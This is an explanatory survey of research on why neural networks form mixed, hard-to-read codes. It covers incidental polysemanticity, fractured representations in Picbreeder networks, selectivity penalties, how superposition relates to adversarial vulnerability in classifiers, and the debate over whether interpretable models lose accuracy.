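Even when training pushes each feature onto a single neuron, two features can land on the same one. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity, because it comes from the random starting weights and the course of training, not from a shortage of neurons.

Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the mechanism in a toy network much like the one that Elhage and colleagues used. It has *n* features and at least as many neurons, *m*, and no biases. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. The main addition is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total size of the activations. If *w*ᵢ lists the weights from feature *i* to the neurons, the loss is

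Σᵢ [(1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)² + λ‖*w*ᵢ‖₁]

The first term is smallest when *w*ᵢ has length 1, so that the feature is recovered at full strength. The second increases only with positive interference, because the ReLU at the output removes negative interference. The last is the penalty, where ‖*w*ᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and λ sets the penalty's strength.

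If we ignore interference and constant factors, a weight of size *s* changes at the rate (1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)*s* − λ. Growth is proportional to the weight's size, while the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, so the gap between large and small weights widens. For example, if a feature has weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to three neurons, and λ is 0.03, then the squared length |*w*ᵢ|² is 0.9 and the weights change at rates of 0.05, 0.02 and −0.02. By the time the squared length reaches 0.95, the middle weight is shrinking too. Eventually one neuron carries the feature alone, usually the one that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

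Two features have the same strongest neuron at the start with probability 1/*m*. If their weights to it have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses its place there. If the signs are opposite, one weight settles near 1 and the other near −1. The output ReLU then separates the two features perfectly, because the training data never contain both. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features and about half the collisions are of this harmless kind, so the expected number of shared neurons is about *n*²/4*m*. For 256 features that gives:

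| Neurons | Neurons per feature | Expected shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 64 | 1 |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The counts followed this formula fairly closely. Widening the network is therefore a poor solution, because the number of neurons has to grow with the square of the number of features.

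The penalty also keeps the two features on the same neuron. If one of them began to move to an empty neuron, its weights halfway there would be 0.71 on the old neuron and 0.71 on the new one. The weight vector would still have length 1 and the feature would still be read exactly, but the penalty would have risen from λ to 1.41λ. The shared and separate arrangements have equal loss, so gradient descent would have to increase the loss to reach a solution that is no better.

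Lecomte and colleagues name noise in the neurons as another possible cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* gives the example of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. This can favor networks that keep copies of a feature on several neurons, and the extra copies give features more chances to overlap.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on the training data, in which two features never occur together. If they did, they would cancel, like the two features sharing one dimension described earlier. The commenter predicted that shared neurons would become much rarer, and might vanish, if features occurred together often enough. The reply was that this should be tested, but that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together in practice.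 L1 penalties on activations are also uncommon in modern training, though other factors, such as nonlinear functions, might have a similar effect.

If chance causes some of the mixing, a trained network might be repairable. The report suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, adding a little noise, and training for a few more steps. Each copy might then take over one feature. The report describes no test of the method, and it leaves open whether most polysemantic neurons in real networks arose by chance or from a lack of space.

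### The same skull from two networks

Besides mixing intact features in a shared neuron, a network can break a single concept into pieces. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, call a representation fractured when a network handles one concept through several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled when mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce both. Such training typically uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. They compare the result to spaghetti code and contrast it with a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and keeps the concepts separate.

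The evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour. A researcher can make the same kind of picture for any neuron inside the network to see how it responds to every possible input, which nobody can do for a language model.

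The networks that Kumar and colleagues admired came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors picked the images they liked from a set of fifteen, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT altered and recombined the networks behind them to make the next fifteen. The process had no target image. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. The researchers rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The resulting picture looks the same as the original.

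The neurons in the evolved and trained networks show different patterns. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Its neurons produce only 24 distinct pictures. The trained network's neurons show a patchwork of irregular, finely detailed patterns, and the two halves of the skull do not match until the output layer.

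Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changes to the trained networks mostly smeared the image or broke its symmetry. The published figures show selected weights, though the complete set is available. The disorder also appeared in networks that used only ReLUs, so the Picbreeder networks' unusual mixture of nonlinear functions does not explain it.

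Kumar and colleagues tested in two ways whether the trained network has an equally tidy code hidden by a rotation, and found little evidence that it does. Rotating each layer to its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, made the pictures only slightly more orderly. They then varied the weights along random directions, which is equivalent to varying one weight after a random rotation. The evolved skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained one still lost its structure.

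This check gives stronger evidence about symmetry than about the separation of parts. Any weighted sum of symmetric pictures is symmetric, so if every feature in a layer were symmetric, its neurons would be too, whatever the rotation. Some neurons are asymmetric, so some features must be too. But a random direction mixes features even when other axes would keep them apart, so these sweeps could easily miss a rotation that separates the eyes from the mouth.

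### How far the skull generalises

The two networks have very different histories. Symmetry entered the evolved network's ancestry between the 20th and 36th generations, long before any skull appeared, and everything later was built on top of it. The trained network learned from a single picture. Its loss didn't reward treating the two halves of the skull as one thing, since it never had to draw a second skull. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and ask what would happen with two skulls, or trillions. The network might eventually unify its code, or it might add more fragments.

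Human taste is a harder factor to remove. People like symmetry, and Picbreeder's visitors could only continue from a picture if some of its mutated offspring appealed to them. Over many generations they therefore favoured networks in which small changes to the weights have effects that make sense to people, which is what the weight sweeps measure. A 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley supports the idea that this selection mattered. They used NEAT without human selectors to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and got networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. So NEAT alone probably doesn't explain the tidy codes, although starting with small networks may have helped. In 2026 a group led by Earle rebuilt Picbreeder with AI agents choosing the pictures, which could help to isolate the effect of human judgement.

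Kumar and colleagues call the setting a toy domain and don't argue that evolution is a better way to train networks. They say other uses of SGD might avoid the problem, and that the architectures of language models might already reduce it.

Most of Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is behavioural. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but when asked to add three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time instead of nine. This suggests separate mechanisms for what should be one skill. GPT-4 got both right, but Kumar and colleagues reply that a later model may have unified its arithmetic or may just have separate mechanisms that cover more cases. That is possible, but then neither failure nor success settles the matter, and testing the hypothesis requires measurements inside the network.

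They also suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons are likely consequences of fractured, entangled circuitry. The toy models give a reason to doubt that this is always the cause, because in them superposition is an efficient way for a network to represent more features than it has dimensions.

### Adding a loss for regular codes

If the loss leaves the internal code undetermined, one remedy is to add something to the loss. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried this with two members of the original team, Lehman and Stanley. They trained each network together with a small second one, which they call a unified factored organizer. The second network is an autoencoder: it squeezes its input through a bottleneck of a few numbers and tries to rebuild it. Its input is the main network's activations, and the main network trains on

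total loss = task loss + λ × rebuilding error

The main network therefore has to solve its task with activations that a much smaller autoencoder can compress. The method first rescales the activations so that the main network cannot lower the reconstruction error simply by shrinking them. It also updates the autoencoder only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise the autoencoder might adapt to the irregular patterns, which would reduce the pressure on the main network to remove them.

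In one version, the autoencoder compresses a single neuron's responses across many inputs, and in the other it compresses a whole layer's response to one input. On a Picbreeder butterfly, both versions produced neurons that were visibly more symmetric than those from ordinary training, though the results varied with the random starting weights. Both networks also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Many neurons in the single-neuron version were redundant, so its code was more regular than factored. The redundancy makes sense because similar patterns are easier to compress into two numbers.

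In the numerical test, a small transformer learned division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic with 9,312 problems. Networks trained on half of them often memorise the answers first and learn to solve the other half only much later, a delay known as grokking. Sheppard and colleagues counted the training steps until accuracy on the unseen half reached 99%. The best results came from compressing attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token. All these runs also used weight decay, and the figures are medians over eight runs.

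| Autoencoder | Compressing one attention link across problems | Compressing a layer's attention on one problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 steps | 98,000 steps |
| Random and never updated | only 1 run in 8 succeeded | 33,000 |
| Updated on everything | 38,000 | 41,000 |
| Updated selectively | 8,000 | 13,000 |

The best version was about 12 times as fast as weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, a factor of 114, although two of the eight runs never reached 99%. These speedups are measured in steps, and each step takes more compute because there are two networks to train.

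In the last column, the random autoencoder cut the time by two thirds without learning anything about the main network, so much of the benefit may come from forcing activations into few dimensions. The experiment supports a link between regular codes and generalisation on one small task, but it doesn't test whether people find the resulting transformer easier to understand. The single-neuron version also needs a fixed slot for every possible input, which makes it impractical for language.

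Sheppard and colleagues disagree in part with the idea that an unreadable code is a bad one. They argue that researchers cannot yet tell a jumble of special cases from a good solution that is merely unfamiliar, and they explicitly decline to treat polysemantic neurons as a sign of fracture. Their evidence on large models is mixed. Researchers have found smooth, regular shapes in language models' activations for days of the week, colours and counting, but a 2026 study by Dong and colleagues found that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest a testable explanation, that networks may form unified codes for subjects with plenty of training data and fractured ones elsewhere.

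### When several items must be held at once

Some tasks push networks towards readable units without any extra term in the loss. Suppose a network represents four words as the patterns 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101 over four units. Each pattern identifies one word. But if the network has to remember two words by adding their patterns, the first two words and the last two both give 1111, so the sum doesn't show which pair it was. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe. (Here "superposition" means activating several items together, whether or not there are more features than neurons.) A separate unit for each word would avoid the problem.

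*Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) tested whether training leads to this solution in a recurrent network, whose hidden units feed back into themselves and so carry information from one moment to the next. When the network had to code for several words at once in the same units, it developed units that stood for single letters and single words. The more items it had to hold at once, the more such units it learned.

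This seemed to conflict with Hinton and colleagues' case for distributed codes, in which overlapping patterns let a network generalise. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, asked what happens when a network has to do both. Their network had 200 hidden units and 30 input units, one for each of ten opening consonants, ten vowels and ten closing consonants, which combine into 1,000 possible words. It received lists of up to nine words, one word at a time, and had to repeat them in order. They trained one copy on 30 words and another on 300, until each could repeat half of its six-word lists.

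Both copies could repeat lists of familiar words. On new words, the copy with the small vocabulary failed almost completely, while the other did very well. Bowers and colleagues recorded individual hidden units and removed them one at a time, and found that the network had learned local codes when it succeeded with new words. They then correctly predicted that earlier memory networks that had failed to generalise would have distributed codes, and that those that had succeeded would have local ones.

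A network with local codes can still generalise if its units represent parts that new inputs reuse. A unit for the whole word "cat" doesn't help with an unfamiliar word, but units for its sounds do, because other words contain the same sounds. This is the compositional code from Olah's example, in which each part has its own unit and a whole is distributed across the units for its parts.

Despite the pressure to separate items, Botvinick and Plaut's 2006 network, on which this work built, recalled lists of familiar letters with a distributed code. The later result may also carry over only partly to current language models. A recurrent network has to fit a whole list into one activation, whereas a transformer keeps a separate activation for each token and can access earlier ones. Two words in a list therefore need not share the same neurons at the same moment, although the features of a single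 token still do.

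## Do mixed codes make networks more accurate or more robust?

Mixed codes can be useful even if they are partly an accident of training. Superposition lets a narrow layer store more features if they are rare, and neurons that respond to combinations make some classifications easier. Information spread over many neurons might also survive damage and generalise better than information held in one, but Shi and colleagues found no general result showing that superposition improves generalisation or robustness. In toy models, superposition makes networks easier to fool.

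### Removing neurons from a trained network

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared networks that had learned a pattern with networks that had to memorise. They trained some networks on correctly labelled images and others on images with partly or completely shuffled labels. They then removed neurons in random order, by fixing their outputs at zero, and measured how quickly accuracy on the training images fell. Accuracy on new images would be uninformative because shuffled labels contain no pattern to generalise. The memorising networks lost accuracy after fewer removals. They were also more sensitive to random noise added to all the neurons at once, which tests directions other than the individual neurons.

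Morcos and colleagues reasoned that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so random damage is more likely to hit something the network needs. They saw the same relationship among networks trained only on correct labels. Of 200 such networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the five that generalised best withstood removals better than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 more networks with varied training settings, the rank correlation between resistance to removal and accuracy on new images was 0.914.

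Networks that generalise tend to depend less on any single direction. This is weak evidence that unreadable codes are useful, because a network could also reduce this dependence by keeping several copies of a readable neuron.

To study individual units, Morcos and colleagues used a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average output for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. (In networks that scan an image with filters, a "unit" is one filter, with its output averaged over the image.)

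The damage caused by removing a unit indicates how much the network relies on it. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, this damage was only weakly related to the unit's selectivity, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found much the same when they removed groups of neurons chosen from a whole network. But when they worked one layer at a time, removing the neurons most informative about the class usually did more damage than removing neurons at random. They call this an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within several groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Later layers have more selective neurons, but many of these duplicate each other,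 so losing some does little damage. Neurons in early layers are less selective, but all the later layers depend on them.

The paradox is probably not the whole explanation. Morcos and colleagues also calculated the CIFAR-10 correlation separately for each layer, and it was still negative in the early layers. The networks also differed, because Amjad and colleagues used ones without filters. Their results were less clear when they used batch normalisation, a rescaling step that Morcos and colleagues used in their image-scanning networks and found to reduce selectivity.

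Overall accuracy can also hide what selective units do. Amjad and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Zhou and colleagues on AlexNet, an early image classifier. Removing the ten units most informative about one class cut the network's detection of that class by more than 40% on average but had little effect on overall accuracy.

### Changing selectivity during training

Removing a neuron shows how a finished network copes without something it had learned to use. It can't show whether the network needed to learn it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

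loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. The mean covers every layer except the last, which has to be selective because its units stand for the classes. For each setting, Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks with different random starting weights.

The main test used ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Without the extra term, mean selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy on new images was 51.57%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the ordinary network, while stronger penalties reduced accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% when α was 5.

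Reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy in their other two networks. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy when they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5, and lost about two points at a factor of 20. A third network, similar to VGG16, lost half a point at a factor of five. Networks thus learned more class selectivity than they needed.

A network could satisfy such a penalty by rotating its code, so that no single unit looked selective but some weighted sum of units still was. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the weighted sums with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they could find fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two filter layers, where it hardly changed. In the other layers, then, selectivity had not simply shifted from single units to weighted sums.

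Networks may learn class-selective units because these units help early in training, even if they are largely unnecessary later. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a larger classifier, ResNet-50, through training. Selectivity in its early and middle layers rose sharply during the first pass through the data and then fell over the next few. Penalising selectivity in these layers from the start made the network less accurate, but starting the same strong penalty after the first pass hardly reduced accuracy. Rewarding selectivity in the early passes did not help.

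Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network behaves almost linearly at first, so later layers can use class information from early layers as a crude shortcut. Selective units in a finished network may be left over from that stage. But even at that early stage, removing selective units from the early and middle layers did less damage than removing units at random.

### Readable units can score low

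Class selectivity is an imperfect measure of readability. Suppose that 100 of 200 classes are animals, and a unit outputs 1 for every animal and 0 for everything else. The unit is easy to label, but if we leave out one animal class, its average output over the other 199 classes is 99/199, or about 0.50, so it scores only 0.34. That is about the average in the unpenalised ResNet18. A polysemantic unit that responds equally to goldfish and school buses, and to nothing else, scores 0.99.

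A penalty on class selectivity could push a network towards general features that many classes share, such as "animal" or "has wheels". These might be easier to interpret than the units they replace. Leavitt and Morcos did not test whether people could interpret the units, so we can't attribute their accuracy gain to opacity. Morcos and colleagues had already cautioned that they measured selectivity for classes, not features.

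Studies of language networks have tested narrower properties, with mixed results. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe work by Dalvi and colleagues, who found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. Donnelly and Roegiest, by contrast, removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. A readable neuron can evidently be one of several places where a network stores the same information.

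### When combining variables helps

Neuroscientists have a better-defined argument for mixing. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two on-off neurons, where the class is 1 when exactly one is on. If all four combinations are equally common, neither neuron alone gives any information about the class, although together they determine it.

| *a* | *b* | Class | Combined neuron *ab* | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* |
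|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No weighted sum of *a* and *b* can separate the classes with a single cut-off. For any such sum, the values in the two middle rows have the same total as those in the first and last rows, so the middle pair can't both be above the cut-off while the other pair are both below it. Adding a neuron that computes the product *ab* solves the problem, as the last column shows. The added neuron has to combine *a* and *b* nonlinearly, because a weighted sum can already compute linear combinations such as *a* + *b*.

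Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to combinations of the variables in a task. Shi and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Rigotti and colleagues showed that nonlinear mixing raises the number of independent dimensions that brain activity spans across task conditions. With more dimensions, a linear readout can divide the conditions in more ways. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, the estimated number of dimensions reached its maximum after the researchers enlarged their sample of neurons by resampling. It stayed below the maximum in a simulated population with the same noise, in which each neuron responded to only one variable.

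A readable code can also have this benefit. The neuron *ab* means "both are on", which is as easy to label as *a* or *b*. The code becomes harder to read when neurons combine many variables in arbitrary ways, since ten on-off variables already have 1,024 combinations.

Mixing can also make it harder to recover the separate variables. Suppose the two neurons instead output 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* and 0.25*a* + 0.75*b*, each with independent noise of variance σ². To recover *a*, a reader takes 1.5 times the first neuron's output minus 0.5 times the second's. This removes *b* but raises the noise variance to (1.5² + 0.5²)σ², or 2.5σ². If all the weights were 0.5, the two neurons would carry the same signal and the reader could not separate the variables.

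Orhan and Ma studied this loss of accuracy in 2015 for larger populations of neurons. Shi and colleagues report that, in their model, mixing by averaging reduced accuracy more than either halving the strength of the neurons' responses or doubling their variability relative to their average response. But the result applies to mixing with non-negative weights. The 45-degree rotation from the earlier example uses a negative weight, and recovering the features from it leaves the noise variance at σ². Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit tasks that need a function of the variables, such as the class in the table, more than the variables themselves.

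In a 2026 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Kong and colleagues split neurons into a larger number with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights fixed. On logical tasks, this reduced measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, most of all where many features had shared each neuron. Splitting the neurons at random worked almost as well, so the improvement may have come from having more neurons. In a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, small networks trained to imitate another network learned faster when they had a layer too narrow for all the features. The exponent that describes how fast the loss fell was up to ten times as large as without the narrow layer. Nobody has shown a comparable speed-up in language models.

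### Ordinary damage and deliberate attacks

Whether mixed codes make a network more robust depends on the kind of disturbance it faces. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested whether their selectivity penalty helps networks classify corrupted images. In ResNet18, the penalty raised average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images from 13.5% to 17% and helped with all 15 kinds of corruption. Results for other networks were similar, though the penalty did not help with every kind of corruption.

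But networks with lower class selectivity were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to make the network give a wrong answer where a person would still give the right one. Leavitt and Morcos found that the units in these networks responded more consistently to changes in the input, and they suggest that this gives an attacker more to exploit.

Interference in superposition does more harm in the worst case than on average, because an attacker can choose changes to the input that make the errors add up instead of cancelling.

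Suppose the five feature directions in the pentagon described earlier all have length 1. An attacker who changes only the first feature's input by ε moves its raw reading by ε. Spreading a change of the same total size over all five inputs, in proportion to their overlaps with the first, moves the reading by ε√(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²), or 1.58ε. In general, if *n* features share *m* dimensions as evenly as possible, spreading the change this way multiplies its effect by √(*n*/*m*). The bias that removes small errors on ordinary inputs may then be too weak to remove the larger error.

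Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy model. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial changes of up to a tenth of the average input size. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the test to 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and found that vulnerability generally rose with the number of features stored per dimension. It dipped markedly once, where the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

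They also tested whether robustness affects superposition. They used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. The resulting networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension, so in this toy setting superposition and vulnerability affect each other.

### Attacks on a narrow layer

A classifier allows a cleaner test because researchers can read the direction for each class from the weights of the last layer. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a task in which each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. This let them check after each attack whether the right answer had changed. The network had to pass the evidence for *k* classes through a layer of *m* dimensions.

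The best way to make such a network mistake class 1 for class 2 is to change each input in proportion to the dot product of its direction with *w*₂ − *w*₁, the difference between the two class directions. Let *w*₁ = (1, 0) and *w*₂ = (0, 1), so the difference is (−1, 1). If a third class has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its dot product with the difference is 0, and the attack does not change its input. If its direction is (0.71, −0.71), its dot product is −1.41, compared with −1 for class 1 and 1 for class 2. The attack then changes the third class's input most, although the mistake involves only classes 1 and 2.

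Attacks found by a standard search closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The formula also explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the training data left the arrangement of classes largely to chance, but 98% transferred when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

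Three controls tested whether superposition was responsible. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes left its inputs alone. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured the share of inputs the network still classified correctly under attack:

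| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

These figures include ordinary mistakes, which is partly why accuracy is below 100% even with one class per dimension. More classes could also make the task harder without any superposition, but this seems to explain little of the decline. The network was 92.0% accurate with five classes in five dimensions, but only 31.0% accurate with six classes in two dimensions.

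Superposition is therefore enough to cause adversarial vulnerability, at least in this small network. Stevinson and colleagues do not argue that it is the only cause. They also trained vision transformers, a more realistic kind of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's effects on the classes it was not aimed at. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay had a similar effect to a narrow layer, because it made the network use fewer dimensions.

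But Shi and colleagues note that these transformers had low adversarial robustness at every width. Giving the classes enough room in the last layer did not make the models robust, so they must have had other weaknesses, possibly including superposition in earlier layers.

### Conflicting measurements in larger networks

Nobody can count the true features in a larger network, so researchers have to measure superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, to compare ordinary ResNet18 networks with versions that other researchers had adversarially trained. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility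 that adversarial training simplifies activations in other ways.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders differently and got a conflicting result. They calculated each latent's share *p*ᵢ of the total activation across many inputs, and from these shares an effective number of features:

*F* = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares give *F* = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, *F* is about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is *F* divided by the number of neurons, and in toy models it correlated at 0.94 with the known value.

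Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes increased the effective number of features while making the network more robust. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce that number. It tended to rise when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, and to fall when the task was complex or capacity was limited.

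The two sets of results may be compatible. A layer with spare capacity can use more features without increasing their overlap, so a higher feature count doesn't necessarily mean more interference. Both measures also depend on how well the autoencoders recover the network's real features. The link between superposition and vulnerability is well supported in small networks but still unsettled in large ones.

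### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Another explanation for adversarial attacks, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that images contain non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change can disrupt. People see them as noise, if at all. Training a network for accuracy encourages it to use these features because they improve its predictions.

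The best-known evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" came from deliberately mislabelled images. The researchers altered pictures so that a network would misclassify them, then labelled each with the wrong class the attack had aimed for, so a picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures still learned to classify ordinary images. The alterations must have contained something that also helps to identify real cats.

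If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some of a network's accuracy comes from patterns that mean nothing to people, and a network restricted to meaningful features would lose that accuracy. Gorton and Lewis interpret the same experiment differently. They think an attack works by activating many useful features that interfere with the target. The combination looks like noise because the features have nothing else in common, but each might be meaningful on its own. Accuracy would then depend on the network having enough room for the features, not on patterns people can't understand.

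Adversarial training tends to make neurons easier to interpret and to lower accuracy on ordinary images. Both accounts could explain this. The network might be losing brittle patterns, or it might be losing storage space in exchange for less interference.

The artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues contains no non-robust features, since every input is genuine evidence for one class, yet attacks succeed as soon as the classes have to share dimensions. Networks can therefore be vulnerable to adversarial attacks without such features. Real photographs may still contain them, and Stevinson and colleagues present their explanation as an addition to that of Ilyas and colleagues. A decisive test would change the amount of superposition throughout a real image classifier while keeping its training data the same, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this.

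## Are simple, readable models less accurate than black boxes?

People who want a readable model can avoid neural networks altogether. Banks and hospitals have long used models small enough to print on a page. If these predict as well as a network, there is little reason to accept the network's opaque code. Many engineers assume that these simple models are less accurate, and call the supposed conflict the accuracy–interpretability trade-off.

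### Models small enough to read

The most familiar readable model is the linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A scoring system is a linear model with a few whole-number weights, such as two points for each missed payment. A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and a decision tree applies one test after another until it reaches a prediction.

Generalised additive models are more flexible. They have the form

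*g*(expected outcome) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

where each *f* is a curve for one input and *g* is a fixed function that puts the outcome on a suitable scale. As *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) explains, the curves can have any shape, which makes these models more accurate than linear ones. A reader can still plot each curve and see everything that one input contributes. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of predicting whether someone will commit another crime. In a linear model, each extra year of age has to change the score by the same amount, whereas a curve can fall through early adulthood and then level off.

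Additive models cannot represent interactions between inputs. A sum of curves fails on the earlier example, where the class is 1 when exactly one of two neurons is on, for the same reason a weighted sum does. A tree with three questions solves it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose accuracy where complicated interactions dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data (data in rows and named columns), particularly when the dataset is small.

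Black boxes include neural networks and large collections of decision trees. A random forest averages hundreds of trees trained on random variations of the data. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the remaining errors. A person can read any one of the trees but can't follow hundreds at once.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the class of additive models includes linear models, which include scoring systems. The best model in a larger class always fits the training data at least as well as the best model in a smaller class inside it. A model from the smaller class can still be more accurate on new data, because a flexible model may have fitted chance patterns in the training data. Only tests on new data can therefore show whether readable models are less accurate in practice.

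### Breiman's case and Rudin's reply

Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, made the best-known case for opaque models in 2001. Statisticians at the time often assumed that a simple equation had generated their data, fitted it, and drew conclusions from its coefficients without checking how well it predicted new cases. Breiman objected that these conclusions were unreliable if the equation described nature badly. Two statisticians could also fit different equations to the same data, find that both passed the standard tests, and reach different conclusions about how the world works. Breiman called this multitude of similarly good models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

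Breiman wanted to judge models by their accuracy on new data, and thought that complex models were usually more accurate. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but only B for prediction, and called the conflict between the two goals the Occam dilemma.

Rudin replies that the B grade applies to one algorithm, Breiman's CART, not to trees in general. CART, published in 1984, chooses questions by rules of thumb and then prunes the result, so it can miss the best small tree. Newer algorithms search directly for accurate small trees and can find them in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Rudin also thinks Breiman's idea of a simple model left out additive models.

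Contrary evidence already existed in 2001. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac, wrote in a published comment that models using from 27 to 36 borrower characteristics performed equally well on test data. Adding interactions did not help. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that this was an exception.

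In a 2019 article, Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, rather than black boxes with added explanations. An explanation made afterwards cannot match the black box everywhere, because one that did could replace it. People relying on the explanation also may not know where it is wrong. Rudin also argued that black boxes, which are usually defended for their accuracy, often have no significant advantage when the data come as meaningful, structured inputs.

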